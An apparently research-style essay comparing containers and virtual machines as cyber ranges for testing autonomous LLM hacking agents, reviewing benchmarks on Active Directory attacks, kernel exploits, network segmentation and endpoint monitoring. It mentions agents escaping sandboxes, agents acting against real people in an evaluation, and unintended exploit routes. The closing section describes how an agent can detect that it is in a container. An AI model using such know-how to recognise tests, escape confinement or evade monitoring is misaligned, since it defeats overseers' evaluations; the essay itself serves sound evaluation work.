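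### Happe and Cito's early 2025 experiment

Happe and Cito ran the first autonomous language-model agent on GOAD in January 2025. Their program, Cochise, used two OpenAI models. The reasoning model o1 kept a plan as a tree of tasks and chose the next task. GPT-4o turned each task into commands for a Kali Linux VM on the same network as the targets. The language models and the control program were outside that network.

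The experiment assumed the intruder was already on the internal network but had no password. The agent received a list of likely usernames, which GOAD's walkthrough had derived from the cast of the television series. It could crack passwords offline, but Happe and Cito told it not to guess them by brute force against live servers. They also ruled out the vulnerability scanner OpenVAS, because in early tests the agent installed it and waited hours for its database to update.

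Each run lasted up to two hours. Happe and Cito planned to stop when two runs in a row produced no new accounts or leads, and they reached that point after six runs. They counted an account as compromised only if the agent had its password or could use its hash or ticket.

| Run | Accounts compromised | Leads left to follow | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | $18.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | $9.30 |
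| 3 | 3 | 8 | $25.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | $35.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | $16.89 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | $32.93 |

The runs compromised five different accounts. Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per account, which they got by averaging the cost per account of each of the six runs. Dividing the total cost of $138.93 by the 11 successes gives $12.63, and dividing it by the five distinct accounts gives $27.79. The paper compares its figure favourably with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies charge, but the two are hard to compare without knowing how many accounts a professional would compromise in an hour.

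The result does not mean that Cochise controlled any of the domains, because an account can belong to an ordinary employee. In one run, it obtained an encrypted Kerberos reply for an account named Missandei, cracked the password offline and confirmed that it worked. A Samba controller could have supported the same attack. The agent most often guessed or cracked passwords and searched network shares, and next most often attacked Kerberos tickets. Much of what this early agent did would therefore have been possible on a well-built container range.

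A graph simulation would have left out most of the agent's difficulties. On average, 35.9% of its commands were invalid. The password cracker hashcat failed in 94% of calls because the agent gave it hashes that were incomplete or in the wrong format. In the Missandei attack, the agent had to obtain the reply a second time before the cracking software accepted it.

Since GOAD is public, a model might have learned its passwords during training. Happe and Cito searched the logs for steps that the agent could not have derived from what it had seen during the run, such as using a correct password without first finding it, and found none. That check covers only the two models in the study, and newer models may have been trained on more of the walkthroughs that GOAD's users publish.

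### Results from 2026

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several agents on GOAD by the number of hosts they compromised, rather than the number of accounts. With GPT-4o, Cochise compromised one of the five hosts and the four general-purpose agents compromised none. With GPT-5, Cochise compromised two and the general-purpose agents compromised one each.

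Deng and colleagues then studied 200 failed attempts on GOAD and two simpler benchmarks. They separated failures caused by missing tools or knowledge from failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting a password found earlier or spending too long on a hopeless route. Planning or memory problems caused 79% of the failures on GOAD, where an attack takes five to ten steps across several hosts. On a set of web challenges that mostly take one to three steps, 68% of failures came from missing tools or knowledge.

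Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, estimates the difficulty of each possible route and abandons those that look too hard. It also keeps hosts, credentials and open sessions in a database outside the model's context window. With GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 in extended reasoning mode, it compromised four of the five GOAD hosts, the same four in all three trials. The other agents in this comparison compromised at most two. A typical run with GPT-5.2 took 186 minutes and cost $28.50.

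PentestGPT v2 compromised four of GOAD's five hosts. Three of the five are domain controllers, so the four must include at least two of them. If compromising a host means gaining administrative control of it, the agent could have taken over at least two domains, which would be a much larger achievement than compromising an ordinary account.

When Deng and colleagues added the agent's components one at a time with GPT-5.2, they got the following results:

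| Version of the agent | GOAD hosts compromised |
|---|---|
| Command line only | 2 of 5 |
| With specialized tools | 2 of 5 |
| With difficulty estimates | 3 of 5 |
| With external memory | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.2 with only a command line did as well as the best of the older agents. Planning and memory accounted for the additional hosts, which suggests that a test confined to one or two hosts would have missed much of the difference between the agents. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and they left Cochise, the strongest of the earlier agents on GOAD, out of the comparison with the newer models because it specializes in Active Directory.

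The most dramatic claims come from *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026), an October preprint that tests NeuroSploit, dos Santos's own program for directing language models through an attack. The preprint reports that all nine models, starting with a valid employee password, took over all three domains. The reported times were 118 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and up to 182 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, and the cost was between $71.50 and $124.80.

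Several errors in the preprint make it hard to tell what dos Santos tested. It gives the first domain controller the name of the second and describes all five machines as Windows Server 2019, although two of GOAD's servers normally run the 2016 version. It gives GOAD's version as 2 in one place and 5.1.2 in another. The design described for the comparison without NeuroSploit amounts to nine runs, but the analysis of failures covers 27. One table lists an attack on group policy, the settings that a domain sends to its computers, among Claude Opus 4.7's successes, but a later passage says the model missed it. The reference list attributes Incalmo, an attack system from Carnegie Mellon University, to Happe.

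Even without these problems, the results would not measure the models alone, because NeuroSploit includes 22 sets of instructions for individual AD attacks and seven for combining them, and these closely match the weaknesses planted in GOAD. The finding that outside structure helps is consistent with Deng and colleagues' results. But the claim that current models routinely take over all of GOAD has little support until someone else repeats the experiment.

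The three studies also measured different things:

| Study | Starting position | What the researchers counted | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito | Internal network, no password | Accounts | 3 in one run, 5 distinct accounts in six runs |
| Deng and colleagues | GOAD network | Hosts | 4 of 5 |
| dos Santos | Internal network with an employee's password | Domains | 3 of 3, unconfirmed |

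The progression from accounts to hosts to domains therefore doesn't show a single score rising. Deng and colleagues provide better evidence of progress because they ran several agents with both older and newer models and counted the same thing each time.

### Linux and cloud targets

Many valuable targets do not use AD. A company that sells an online service may keep its customer data on Linux servers and manage access through a cloud provider. Its production systems may also run in containers. A container range can then be closer to the real network than a range of Windows VMs. An agent that fails on GOAD could still be dangerous to such a company.

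How much it matters that AD is missing depends partly on how many real intrusions involve it, and there appears to be no sound figure for this. In the NeuroSploit preprint, dos Santos states that over 90% of Fortune 1000 companies use AD, citing a general Microsoft product page. Even if correct, that figure measures how common AD is among very large American companies, not how often intruders attack it. Happe and Cito call AD networks a frequent target of ransomware but give no percentage.

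Many networks also combine Windows and Linux machines. *Dracarys* describes a newer lab by Mayfly277, who also built GOAD. The lab has two Windows Server 2025 machines and an Ubuntu server in the same domain, and the attack begins on the Ubuntu server. A container could replace the Ubuntu server if that server's weaknesses do not depend on the kernel, but the Windows servers and the domain would still need VMs.

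## What happens to privilege escalation when every host shares one kernel?

An intruder who breaks into a Linux server through one of its programs usually gets only that program's account, which can do very little. Moving from that account to root is called local privilege escalation. In a container range, an agent can still do this through bad settings, leaked passwords and most flawed programs, because each container has its own copy of them. But all the containers share the host's kernel, so the builder cannot give just one of them a vulnerable kernel, and an agent that takes over the kernel controls the host and every target on it.

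### Classes of local privilege escalation

Ordinary users need root's powers for some tasks, and Linux can grant them in several ways. Sudo runs a command as root if the administrator has written a rule that allows it. A set-user-ID program runs with its owner's permissions, whoever starts it. The program for changing passwords works this way because it has to edit a file that only root may change. An attacker can use either method to become root if the program can do more than the task requires, such as start other programs.

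| Class | What the intruder exploits | In a container |
|---|---|---|
| Sudo rules | A rule that allows too much | Works if the builder installs sudo |
| Set-user-ID programs | A program that runs as root and has too many functions | Works |
| Scheduled jobs | A root job that uses a file the intruder can edit | Works if the builder adds a scheduler |
| Leaked passwords and keys | A root password in a file or command history | Works |
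| System services | A flaw in a program that runs as root | Usually works |
| Kernel | A flaw in the kernel's own code | Only with the server's kernel, and all hosts share the consequences |
| Drivers | A flaw in kernel code that operates a device | Only with the server's drivers |
| Loadable modules | Permission to add code to the kernel | Not for a single host |

The first four classes depend mainly on files and settings, which containers reproduce well. However, Docker's `no-new-privileges` option disables set-user-ID programs, including sudo.

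A flawed database server that runs as root is equally vulnerable in a container and in a VM, but services that mount disks or manage devices may not start in a container, because Docker withholds the permissions they need by default. A builder can grant those permissions, but then an intruder who takes over the service has them too.

Drivers run with the kernel's full privileges, so a flaw in one can be as serious as a flaw elsewhere in the kernel. Many Linux drivers are loadable modules, so a builder could load a vulnerable one on the server, but it would become part of the kernel that every container shares. The same would happen if root in one container were allowed to load modules.

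### A benchmark of twelve configuration flaws

Before testing agents on Active Directory, Happe and Cito built a Linux benchmark with Aaron Kaplan (*LLMs as Hackers*, 2023). It has twelve Debian VMs, each secure except for one planted flaw. The agent logs in with an ordinary account and has 60 rounds to become root, usually running one command per round. Scripts create a new VM for each run and destroy it afterwards.

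Three of the flaws involve sudo or set-user-ID programs, two involve scheduled jobs, and six involve passwords or keys that are weak, reused or left where the agent can find them. In the twelfth, the agent's account belongs to the group that can control the Docker service, which amounts to root access to the machine because Docker runs as root.

Happe and colleagues chose virtual machines partly to protect the computer running the tests. They wrote that VMs would let them include kernel flaws, such as Dirty COW, without putting that computer at risk. They left kernel flaws out, however, because they considered the exploits too unstable for a benchmark and said that existing tools already covered them. One such tool, linux-exploit-suggester 2, matches a machine's kernel to known exploits. Their earlier interviews with professional testers had also suggested that people look for configuration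 flaws by hand and leave flaws in specific software versions to automated tools.

All twelve flaws could therefore exist in containers, even though the benchmark uses full VMs. VMs make kernel tests possible, but the evaluator still has to plant a kernel flaw to run one. A report that an agent "escalated privileges on virtual machines" does not show that the agent can attack a kernel unless the report also lists the flaws.

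The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4-Turbo solved between 33% and 83% of the tasks, depending on how it kept track of its work and whether it received hints. A professional tester solved nine of the twelve tasks (75%), with about five minutes for each. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) reports that small open-weight models had solved only 8–16% of such tasks in earlier work, but that the larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 83% in the 2026 study.

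Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran the same twelve scenarios in containers for *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. They tested each model ten times per scenario, starting a fresh container for every run. To confirm that the agent had become root, they checked whether it could read a random secret in a file that only root could open.

| Model | Runs solved within 20 rounds, out of 120 |
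|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before extra training | 49 (40.8%) |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B, the same model after training on similar tasks | 112 (93.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 (100%) |

Claude Opus 4.7 solved every scenario in every run, so all twelve flaws can be exploited in containers. No model appeared in both studies, so they do not show that the flaws are equally difficult in containers and VMs. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, although it can still measure speed. When limited to five rounds, the small trained model solved 78.3% of runs and Opus 4.7 solved 66.7%.

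All eight of PrivEsc-LLM's failures were in the Docker scenario, which Normann and colleagues had kept out of its training. The model usually became root in a new container it had started, but not on the target. An evaluator who plants the Docker flaw in a container should give the target its own Docker service, because if the target could control the server's Docker service, an agent that solved the task would gain root on the server.

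### Giving one host a vulnerable kernel

Suppose the evaluator wants the office network's database server to have a kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user become root. In the VM version, the builder installs a vulnerable kernel only on the database server's virtual disk.

Choosing that kernel can take some work. *KernJC* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that finds a vulnerable kernel version, chooses the right build options and starts the kernel in a VM. The researchers developed it partly because public vulnerability records are sometimes inaccurate. The US National Vulnerability Database listed every version before 5.12 as vulnerable to one flaw in the kernel's network filter. But versions 5.11.15 to 5.11.22 already contained the fix, so the researchers' test on 5.11.22 failed.

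Running the right kernel version is not always enough to reproduce a flaw, because many of Linux's more than 15,000 build options determine whether a piece of code is in the kernel. Of the 66 kernel flaws that Ruan and colleagues reproduced, 48.5% needed options that are off by default.

An analyst who has built a vulnerable kernel can install it on a physical machine and restart, or boot it in a virtual machine. In the container version of the range, that kernel would have to replace the server's, so every host would have the flaw, and the range could not include two flaws that require different kernel versions.

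The agent's own machine would have the flaw too, because the Compose file for the office network makes that machine another container on the same server. An agent could start by exploiting the kernel flaw that the evaluator planted for the last step of the attack route, and take over the database without sending it a packet.

### Docker's restrictions and the reachable kernel

A program inside a container may be unable to exploit a privilege escalation flaw in the server's kernel, because Docker's default profile blocks some of the system calls that trigger such flaws, including those of io_uring.

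Many other flaws are exploitable only if the attacker can have root's powers inside a user namespace. User namespaces let an ordinary user act as root within a private group of processes, without root's powers over the rest of the machine. This is useful for building sandboxes, but it also lets the user reach parts of the kernel that normally only root can use. Some Linux systems allow any user to create a user namespace, while Docker's default profile prevents a container from doing so. A flaw may therefore be exploitable from an ordinary account on a VM but unreachable from a container on an identical kernel.

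The builder can make one target more realistic by turning off the container's system-call filter or granting the container more permissions. Either change makes the kernel easier to attack, which also removes protection from the server because it runs on the same kernel.

### What a successful exploit takes over

In the VM version, an agent that takes over the database server's kernel controls that server. It can read the customer records and any passwords stored there, but it still has to find a way into the workstation. The evaluator can count the escalation separately from the move to the next host.

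In the container version, the same achievement gives the agent control of the server, so it can read and change the files of every target, including hidden strings it has not yet earned. It may also be able to alter the evaluator's logs. The count of compromised hosts could rise from one to four even though the agent had not moved across the network.

An evaluator can limit the damage by running all the containers inside one VM. An exploit would then take over that VM's kernel, but the hypervisor would separate it from the physical server. The targets would still share a kernel, so one exploit would compromise them all. To test a kernel attack on a single host, the evaluator has to give that host its own kernel, in a full VM or a microVM.

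A failed exploit can also corrupt kernel memory and crash the machine. If the database runs in its own VM, only the database goes down, and the evaluator can record the crash as a consequence of the agent's actions. In a container range, the crash stops every target and the agent's machine, along with any other trials on the same server.

The risk grows with the number of parallel trials. If each of *n* trials has an independent probability *p* of crashing the kernel, the probability of at least one crash is

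1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of 20 independent trials on a server has a 10% risk of crashing the kernel, the chance of at least one crash is about 88%. With containers, a single crash would interrupt all 20 trials because they share the kernel. If every target were a VM with its own kernel, the evaluator would expect to lose about two trials.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks. It has 898 tasks: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must then run code with privileges it should not have and use them to read a secret.

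ExploitGym runs the ordinary programs and V8 in containers, but for the kernel tasks it starts a separate virtual machine each time the agent connects, using KVM and the emulator QEMU. The agent can also ask for a reset, so a crashed kernel does not end the attempt. The paper's abstract says that the researchers packaged everything in "reproducible containerized environments", which could give the false impression that all the targets are containers.

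Inside the VM, the agent's code runs in nsjail, a sandbox that uses namespaces and limited capabilities much as a container does. The secret is on a separate virtual disk. To read it, the agent has to gain control of the kernel, because becoming root in a user namespace does not let a process open the disk.

Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks without two common defences. The first, KASLR, places the kernel at a random memory address at each boot, so an attacker cannot know in advance where its code is. The second stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces. The researchers then turned the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved.

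| Model | Kernel tasks solved, defences off | Of those, solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 of 193 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 of 193 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 193 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 193 | 0 |

The three other models solved none. The fall from 22 to 8 is consistent with the idea that restrictions like Docker's can keep an attacker from reaching a kernel flaw, but the results do not separate the effect of the namespace restriction from that of KASLR.

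These scores probably underestimate what agents can do with more time, because each model had only one two-hour attempt per task. When Claude Mythos Preview had six hours on the whole benchmark, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Nobody knows how many of the tasks are solvable, though, because some of the kernel flaws come from automated bug reports and may not be exploitable.

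Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why kernel tasks are harder than the others. Many kernel flaws depend on precise timing, and small changes in the kernel's version or options can require a different attack. A crash leaves the agent with little information about what went wrong. All processes on a machine also share a pool of kernel memory, so other programs can disturb the arrangement of data that an exploit relies on. In a container range, the other targets and any parallel trials would add to this interference, and the agent's chance of success could depend on how busy the server was.

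The agents often found routes the researchers had not intended. Across all 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210, but used the assigned flaw in only 120 of them. Sometimes it found a more useful flaw nearby or looked for an entirely new one. So even if a builder puts only configuration flaws in a container range, a strong agent may attack the shared kernel.

### Kernel tests on Windows and Android

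Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) test a smaller part of the same skill in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. In their benchmark, KEX-bench, agents try to build one component of an exploit, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen place in kernel memory. An attacker would need further steps to become root or administrator.

KEX-bench has 25 Linux tasks and 20 Windows tasks, all run on virtual machines (VMs). Each Linux attempt starts in a clean VM. The Windows tasks use two VMs, one running the vulnerable system and the other running a debugger that can inspect it after a crash. Of the 20 Windows flaws, 19 are in drivers and similar kernel components.

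Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Given only a description of the flaw and its official fix, it solved 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and one of the 20 Windows tasks. When it also had a working demonstration of the flaw, it solved 23 Linux tasks and 8 Windows tasks. Jang and colleagues warn that the gap between the Linux and Windows results does not show that Windows is harder to attack, because the two sets used different tools and tested different exploit components.

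The main difficulty was turning an error into a controlled effect. Without a demonstration, Opus 4.6 caused a confirmed kernel error in 21 of the 25 Linux tasks, including seven that it failed. For configuration flaws, by contrast, Probst and colleagues found that local models struggled more to discover the flaw than to exploit it. The comparison is imperfect because KEX-bench identifies the flaw for the agent in advance.

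*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) comes closer to measuring complete attacks. It tested whether publicly available models could use fixes to the main Linux kernel to attack Android devices that had not yet received those fixes. Android uses a modified Linux kernel and confines each app with a system-call filter and other restrictions. The agent had to start from an ordinary app, become root and disable SELinux, one of Android's main security mechanisms.

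For each flaw, the researchers built a suitable version of the Android kernel and booted it on a virtual phone. The agents could trigger 38 of the 152 candidate flaws from an ordinary app, and they turned 17 of those into complete exploits. The successful cases took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees. KASLR and Android's other normal defences were on during the final tests.

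Shehada and Qian also adapted some of the exploits to physical Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded. This is evidence that kernel attacks developed on virtual machines can work on real hardware. It also shows that an app's restrictions leave some kernel flaws reachable, so an evaluator should not rely on a container's similar restrictions to protect a server with a vulnerable kernel.

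| Study | Kernel targets | What runs the target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 193 Linux tasks | A VM for each connection | Reading a secret through the assigned flaw |
| Jang and colleagues | 25 Linux and 20 Windows tasks | A VM for Linux, two VMs for Windows | One component of an exploit |
| Shehada and Qian | 152 candidate Android flaws | A virtual phone | Root access and SELinux disabled |

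Percentages from these studies are not interchangeable because the studies define success differently. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced more than half of 100 Linux kernel flaws that people had already shown to be exploitable, but reproducing a flaw only required triggering it, not achieving full privilege escalation.

### How often kernel attacks crash the target

The 2026 studies offer only indirect evidence on crash rates. In KEX-bench, Opus 4.6 caused a kernel error in 84% of the Linux tasks. This figure doesn't measure how often an attempt crashed the machine, because an agent could make many attempts at each task and the count includes memory errors reported by a debugging tool as well as actual kernel faults. In tasks that required control over which instruction the kernel runs next, success meant causing a fault at a chosen address.

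Shehada and Qian ran 170 trials of finished exploits on freshly booted virtual phones, and the median exploit succeeded 90% of the time. A failure does not always mean a crash. The figure also excludes the hours of development, when the agents were deliberately provoking kernel errors to confirm that they had found the flaw.

An agent on a range would have to do much of that exploit development during the test, unless it arrived with a finished exploit. The evaluator should therefore expect crashes even if the final exploit is reliable. Happe and colleagues' worry about instability is still reasonable, but the newer benchmarks deal with it by resetting the VM.

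### Virtual machines as protection for the server

Capable agents have broken out of ordinary sandboxes in tests, which is a safety reason for stronger isolation. An agent that takes over the kernel of its VM must still exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or the virtual hardware to control the physical server. Such flaws exist, so a VM reduces the risk without removing it.

Wang and colleagues kept the agents in Docker containers and put only the kernel targets in VMs, as did Shehada and Qian. Both groups also restricted the agents' network access. Wang and colleagues allowed connections only to a short list of sites for installing software, and Shehada and Qian allowed only package repositories and the service that ran the model. These rules limit ordinary connections from the container, but they are much less useful against an agent that has taken over the kernel its container runs on, because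 that kernel may be the one enforcing them.

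## Can containers imitate corporate network boundaries and defenders' monitoring?

Containers can reproduce most of a company's network layout, including separate segments, firewall rules and decoy hosts. They are much worse at reproducing the security software that companies install on each computer, because that software usually hooks into the kernel and is sold mainly for Windows. An evaluator can use containers to test whether an agent can find its way through a segmented Linux network, but testing whether it can evade a typical company's defences requires virtual machines and a person or system that responds to alerts.

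### Dividing a flat network

If a Compose file names no networks, Docker puts all the file's containers on one network, where they can all reach each other. Kubernetes also lets all containers in a cluster reach each other by default, even when they are on different servers. Most capture-the-flag tasks have this flat layout, as Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. A quick port scan shows the agent everything there is to attack.

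A company network usually has several segments, and firewalls control which connections may pass between them. In Docker, each network in the Compose file is a segment. Docker blocks traffic between these networks, so a connection from one to another normally has to go through a multi-homed host (one that belongs to both networks), such as the office firewall.

The firewall forwards the agent's request to the web server, but a container on an `internal` network has no default route, so the web server cannot route its reply. The builder can add a route on the web server or, more easily, have the firewall replace the source address of each request with its own. With the easier fix, however, the web server's log lists every visitor under the firewall's address, and a defender reading it could not tell the agent from a customer.

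An intruder can also cross between networks through an ordinary multi-homed host. If the office's database server were also on a backup network, an agent that took it over could relay connections into that network. Relaying through SSH, the usual remote-login program, works in a default container. Some other tools create a virtual network card on the attacker's machine, so a builder who runs that machine as a container has to give the container permission to create one.

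Kubernetes divides a network with policies instead of separate cables or switches. A policy selects containers by label and lists the traffic they may receive or send. This abridged one lets only the web server connect to the database:

```yaml
kind: NetworkPolicy
spec:
  podSelector: {matchLabels: {host: database}}
  ingress:
    - from: [{podSelector: {matchLabels: {host: web}}}]
      ports: [{port: 5432}]
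```

Kubernetes relies on a network plugin, such as Cilium, to enforce network policies. Without a suitable plugin, the policies have no effect. Cilium checks each packet using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. It can decide whether to allow a packet based on the sending container's label rather than its network address. The vendor page *AI-ready, powered by Isovalent*, from Logicalis, describes this change as moving to "identity-aware policies".

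Builders can use containers and still avoid flat networks. *A novel autonomous container-based platform for cybersecurity training and research*, for example, describes a Docker-based range with a mechanism for designing complex layouts.

### Virtual switches and firewall appliances

Docker's bridge is a virtual switch, and Proxmox normally connects its virtual machines to the same kind of Linux bridge. Some attacks on the local network, such as ARP spoofing, therefore work on both. In ARP spoofing, an intruder sends neighbouring hosts false address announcements so that they send the intruder the traffic meant for each other. A Docker container has the permission this requires by default.

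The attack fails under Cilium because Cilium's containers do not share an Ethernet segment. Cilium also prevents a common attack on Windows networks, in which a computer broadcasts a request for a host's address and the intruder answers. For these attacks, the choice between Docker's bridge and Cilium matters more than the choice between containers and VMs.

Larger ranges often use VLANs, which let one switch carry several separate networks by tagging each packet with a number. In Stefan and Chitu's *Dynamic cyber range solution*, VLANs on the hypervisor separate more than 100 customers, each with five to seven VMs. Docker can attach containers to VLANs too.

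The firewall itself is harder to replace. OPNsense, the firewall system in the VM version of the office, has an administration page, stored passwords and its own software flaws. An agent could steal the administrator's password, log in and open a port. It couldn't log in to a Kubernetes policy, and a container with packet-filter rules has an administration page or stored passwords only if the builder adds them. A few vendors sell firewalls that run in containers, but most commercial firewalls are physical devices or VMs.

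Using VMs does not guarantee that the network boundary will hold. UK AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with three Active Directory forests, for corporate computers, management and research. The agent was supposed to break into externally reachable hosts before it could reach the internal ones. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a router misconfiguration let the models make connections that appeared to come from inside the network and reach the domain controllers directly.

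UK AISI described the result as an unintended position of "assumed compromise", although the models still had no login credentials. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will have stronger network isolation and will test agents from both outside and inside the network. Whether a test network uses containers or virtual machines, an evaluator should try to cross each boundary by hand before counting an agent's crossing as an achievement.

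### Why endpoint security is hard to place in containers

Companies also monitor the computers themselves, often with endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. An EDR product puts a sensor on each computer that records new processes, file changes and network connections and reports them to a central console. The product can also stop a process or cut the computer off from the network.

Suppose an intruder on Ana's workstation starts a program that reads passwords from memory. The program first has to open the Windows process that holds them. The Windows kernel notifies the EDR product's driver of this request, and the driver can block it before the program reads anything.

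Linux sensors typically load a kernel module or use eBPF, and Docker's default settings prevent a container from doing either. The builder can instead install one sensor on the host server, where it can monitor the processes in every container. Companies that run their own services in containers often do this, so the setup can be realistic for a cloud target.

Monitoring containers with a sensor that runs outside them is less realistic for an office network. On an ordinary Linux server with its own sensor, an intruder who becomes root can try to stop the sensor or interfere with its reports. On the container range, the agent would have to escape from its container before it could try either. The test would therefore measure how well the agent avoids detection, but not whether it can disable the sensor.

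Monitoring that does not depend on the kernel is easier to reproduce. A container can collect logs or scan files for known malware. Suricata, a program that compares network traffic with known attack patterns, can run in the firewall container and inspect all traffic between segments.

Microsoft, CrowdStrike and other large vendors sell Linux sensors, but much of what their products detect is specific to Windows. Each product also has dozens or hundreds of settings, so readers learn little about how strict the endpoint protection was if they are told only that it was on.

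VMs can also fall short here. Credential Guard is a Windows defence that uses a hypervisor to keep login secrets where even an administrator cannot read them, so running it on a VM requires nested virtualization. Zorz reports that UK AISI turned Credential Guard off on the Zero Energy range because it did not work well with nested virtualization. Although the range had real Windows hosts, stealing credentials from their memory may therefore have been easier than on a well-protected company network.

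| Defence | Linux containers | Virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Rules between segments | Yes | Yes |
| Firewall appliance with its own operating system | No | Yes |
| Network intrusion detection | Yes | Yes |
| Decoy hosts and passwords | Yes | Yes |
| Linux endpoint sensor | Usually one on the server for all hosts | One on each host |
| Windows endpoint product | No | Yes |
| Credential Guard | No | Yes, if nested virtualization works well enough |

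The table follows from how these defences work. Nobody appears to have run the same monitored attack on both substrates and compared the alerts.

### UK AISI's decision to use virtual machines

UK AISI faced this choice when it moved from capture-the-flag tasks to ranges. Ghanem said the new networks needed several operating systems, firewalls between hosts, realistic defensive tools, and clues spread across the network, such as a document on one host that might reveal how another part of the network was organized. He also wanted false leads, since exploring a company network involves many of them.

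The institute considered keeping Kubernetes and using Cilium to approximate firewalls, but decided against it because running systems other than Linux and monitoring the network realistically would still have been difficult. Instead, it ran the hosts as VMs under a hypervisor on large physical servers, exploring tools such as Proxmox and Vagrant. Ghanem said this setup gave the institute close control over the network and a fairly safe way to run unpatched software.

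Ghanem did not object that Cilium fails to separate hosts. An evaluator who needs only Linux targets and network rules could agree with everything he said and still choose containers. He offered an engineering judgement, without measurements comparing the two designs.

UK AISI's later publications support his point about operating systems, since Zero Energy consists largely of Windows machines. In April 2026, UK AISI acknowledged in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools and did not penalize a model for setting off alerts. It said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. UK AISI listed the same gaps again in July.

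Zero Energy, a range published that December, filled some of those gaps. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Its defences included automated endpoint protection, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a separate workstation for administrators. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately planted a route through it.

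Virtual machines let the institute install endpoint protection on Windows, but Zero Energy had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described the same limit in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, saying the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

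UK AISI also monitors its agents for safety. In August 2026 it reported that agents with internet access had acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, and it paused its riskiest tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute introduced live monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work. This monitoring protects outsiders from the agent, and it makes the range harder to attack only if the evaluator also uses it to act as a defender.

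### Decoys, scripts and live defenders

Container ranges have become more elaborate since Ghanem's talk. AgentCyberRange, for example, combines segmented networks with defences. But a test environment can be called a "range" without having either feature. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) has ten Docker-based "cyber ranges" with only 14 challenges in total. Several of the challenges come from VulnHub, a collection of vulnerable practice machines, and involve tasks such as guessing a WordPress password and then exploiting a sudo rule.

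A honeypot is a decoy, such as a fake file server or a password left in a document. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any contact suggests an intruder. Honeypots work almost as well in containers as in VMs because what matters is whether the intruder touches them. They can test whether an agent checks a suspiciously easy lead before following it.

Scripts can imitate other defences. For example, a script could make the office firewall block any address that tries more than 20 ports in a minute. An agent that avoids the block by scanning more slowly can adapt to a speed limit, but it may not be able to evade a commercial product, which would combine many signals and might notice the slow scan too. The script could also be stricter than a real security team, which may overlook a port scan among hundreds of other alerts.

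An evaluator can make such tests more informative by recording every alert and deducting points for each one, even if nothing blocks the agent. Two agents that reach the same database would then get different scores if one set off three alerts and the other 300. This comparison is useful within that test network, but it depends on the alert rules the builder wrote.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. These defenders can also be AI agents. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had language-model defenders strengthen the hosts, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. Attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the scenario. A smaller defending model matched a frontier model's results in several scenarios and detected the attacker ten times faster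 in a complex one.

This is evidence that a live defender can substantially change the measured result. Such a defender can read logs, close accounts and change firewall rules in containers as well as in VMs. But its success does not show how the attacker would fare against human analysts using a commercial EDR product.

### How an agent can recognise a container

An agent that takes over a host usually starts by looking around, and a default container is easy to recognise. On the office web server, ordinary commands would give results like these, assuming that the physical server has 128 GB of memory:

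| What the agent checks | Virtual machine | Default Docker container |
|---|---|---|
| `/boot` | Kernel and start-up files | Usually empty |
| Process list | Often more than 100 processes, including the kernel's own | Often fewer than ten |
| Process number 1 | The system's start-up program | The web server or a script |
| Kernel release | 6.1, as expected for Debian 12 | 6.8, from the server |
| Total memory | 4 GB | 128 GB, even if Docker sets a lower limit |
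| `/.dockerenv` | Absent | Present |

Linux also generates a random identifier each time the kernel starts, which programs can read from `/proc/sys/kernel/random/boot_id`. Separate computers have different identifiers, but containers on the same kernel have the same one. An agent with access to both the web server and the database can compare their identifiers and learn that they share a kernel.

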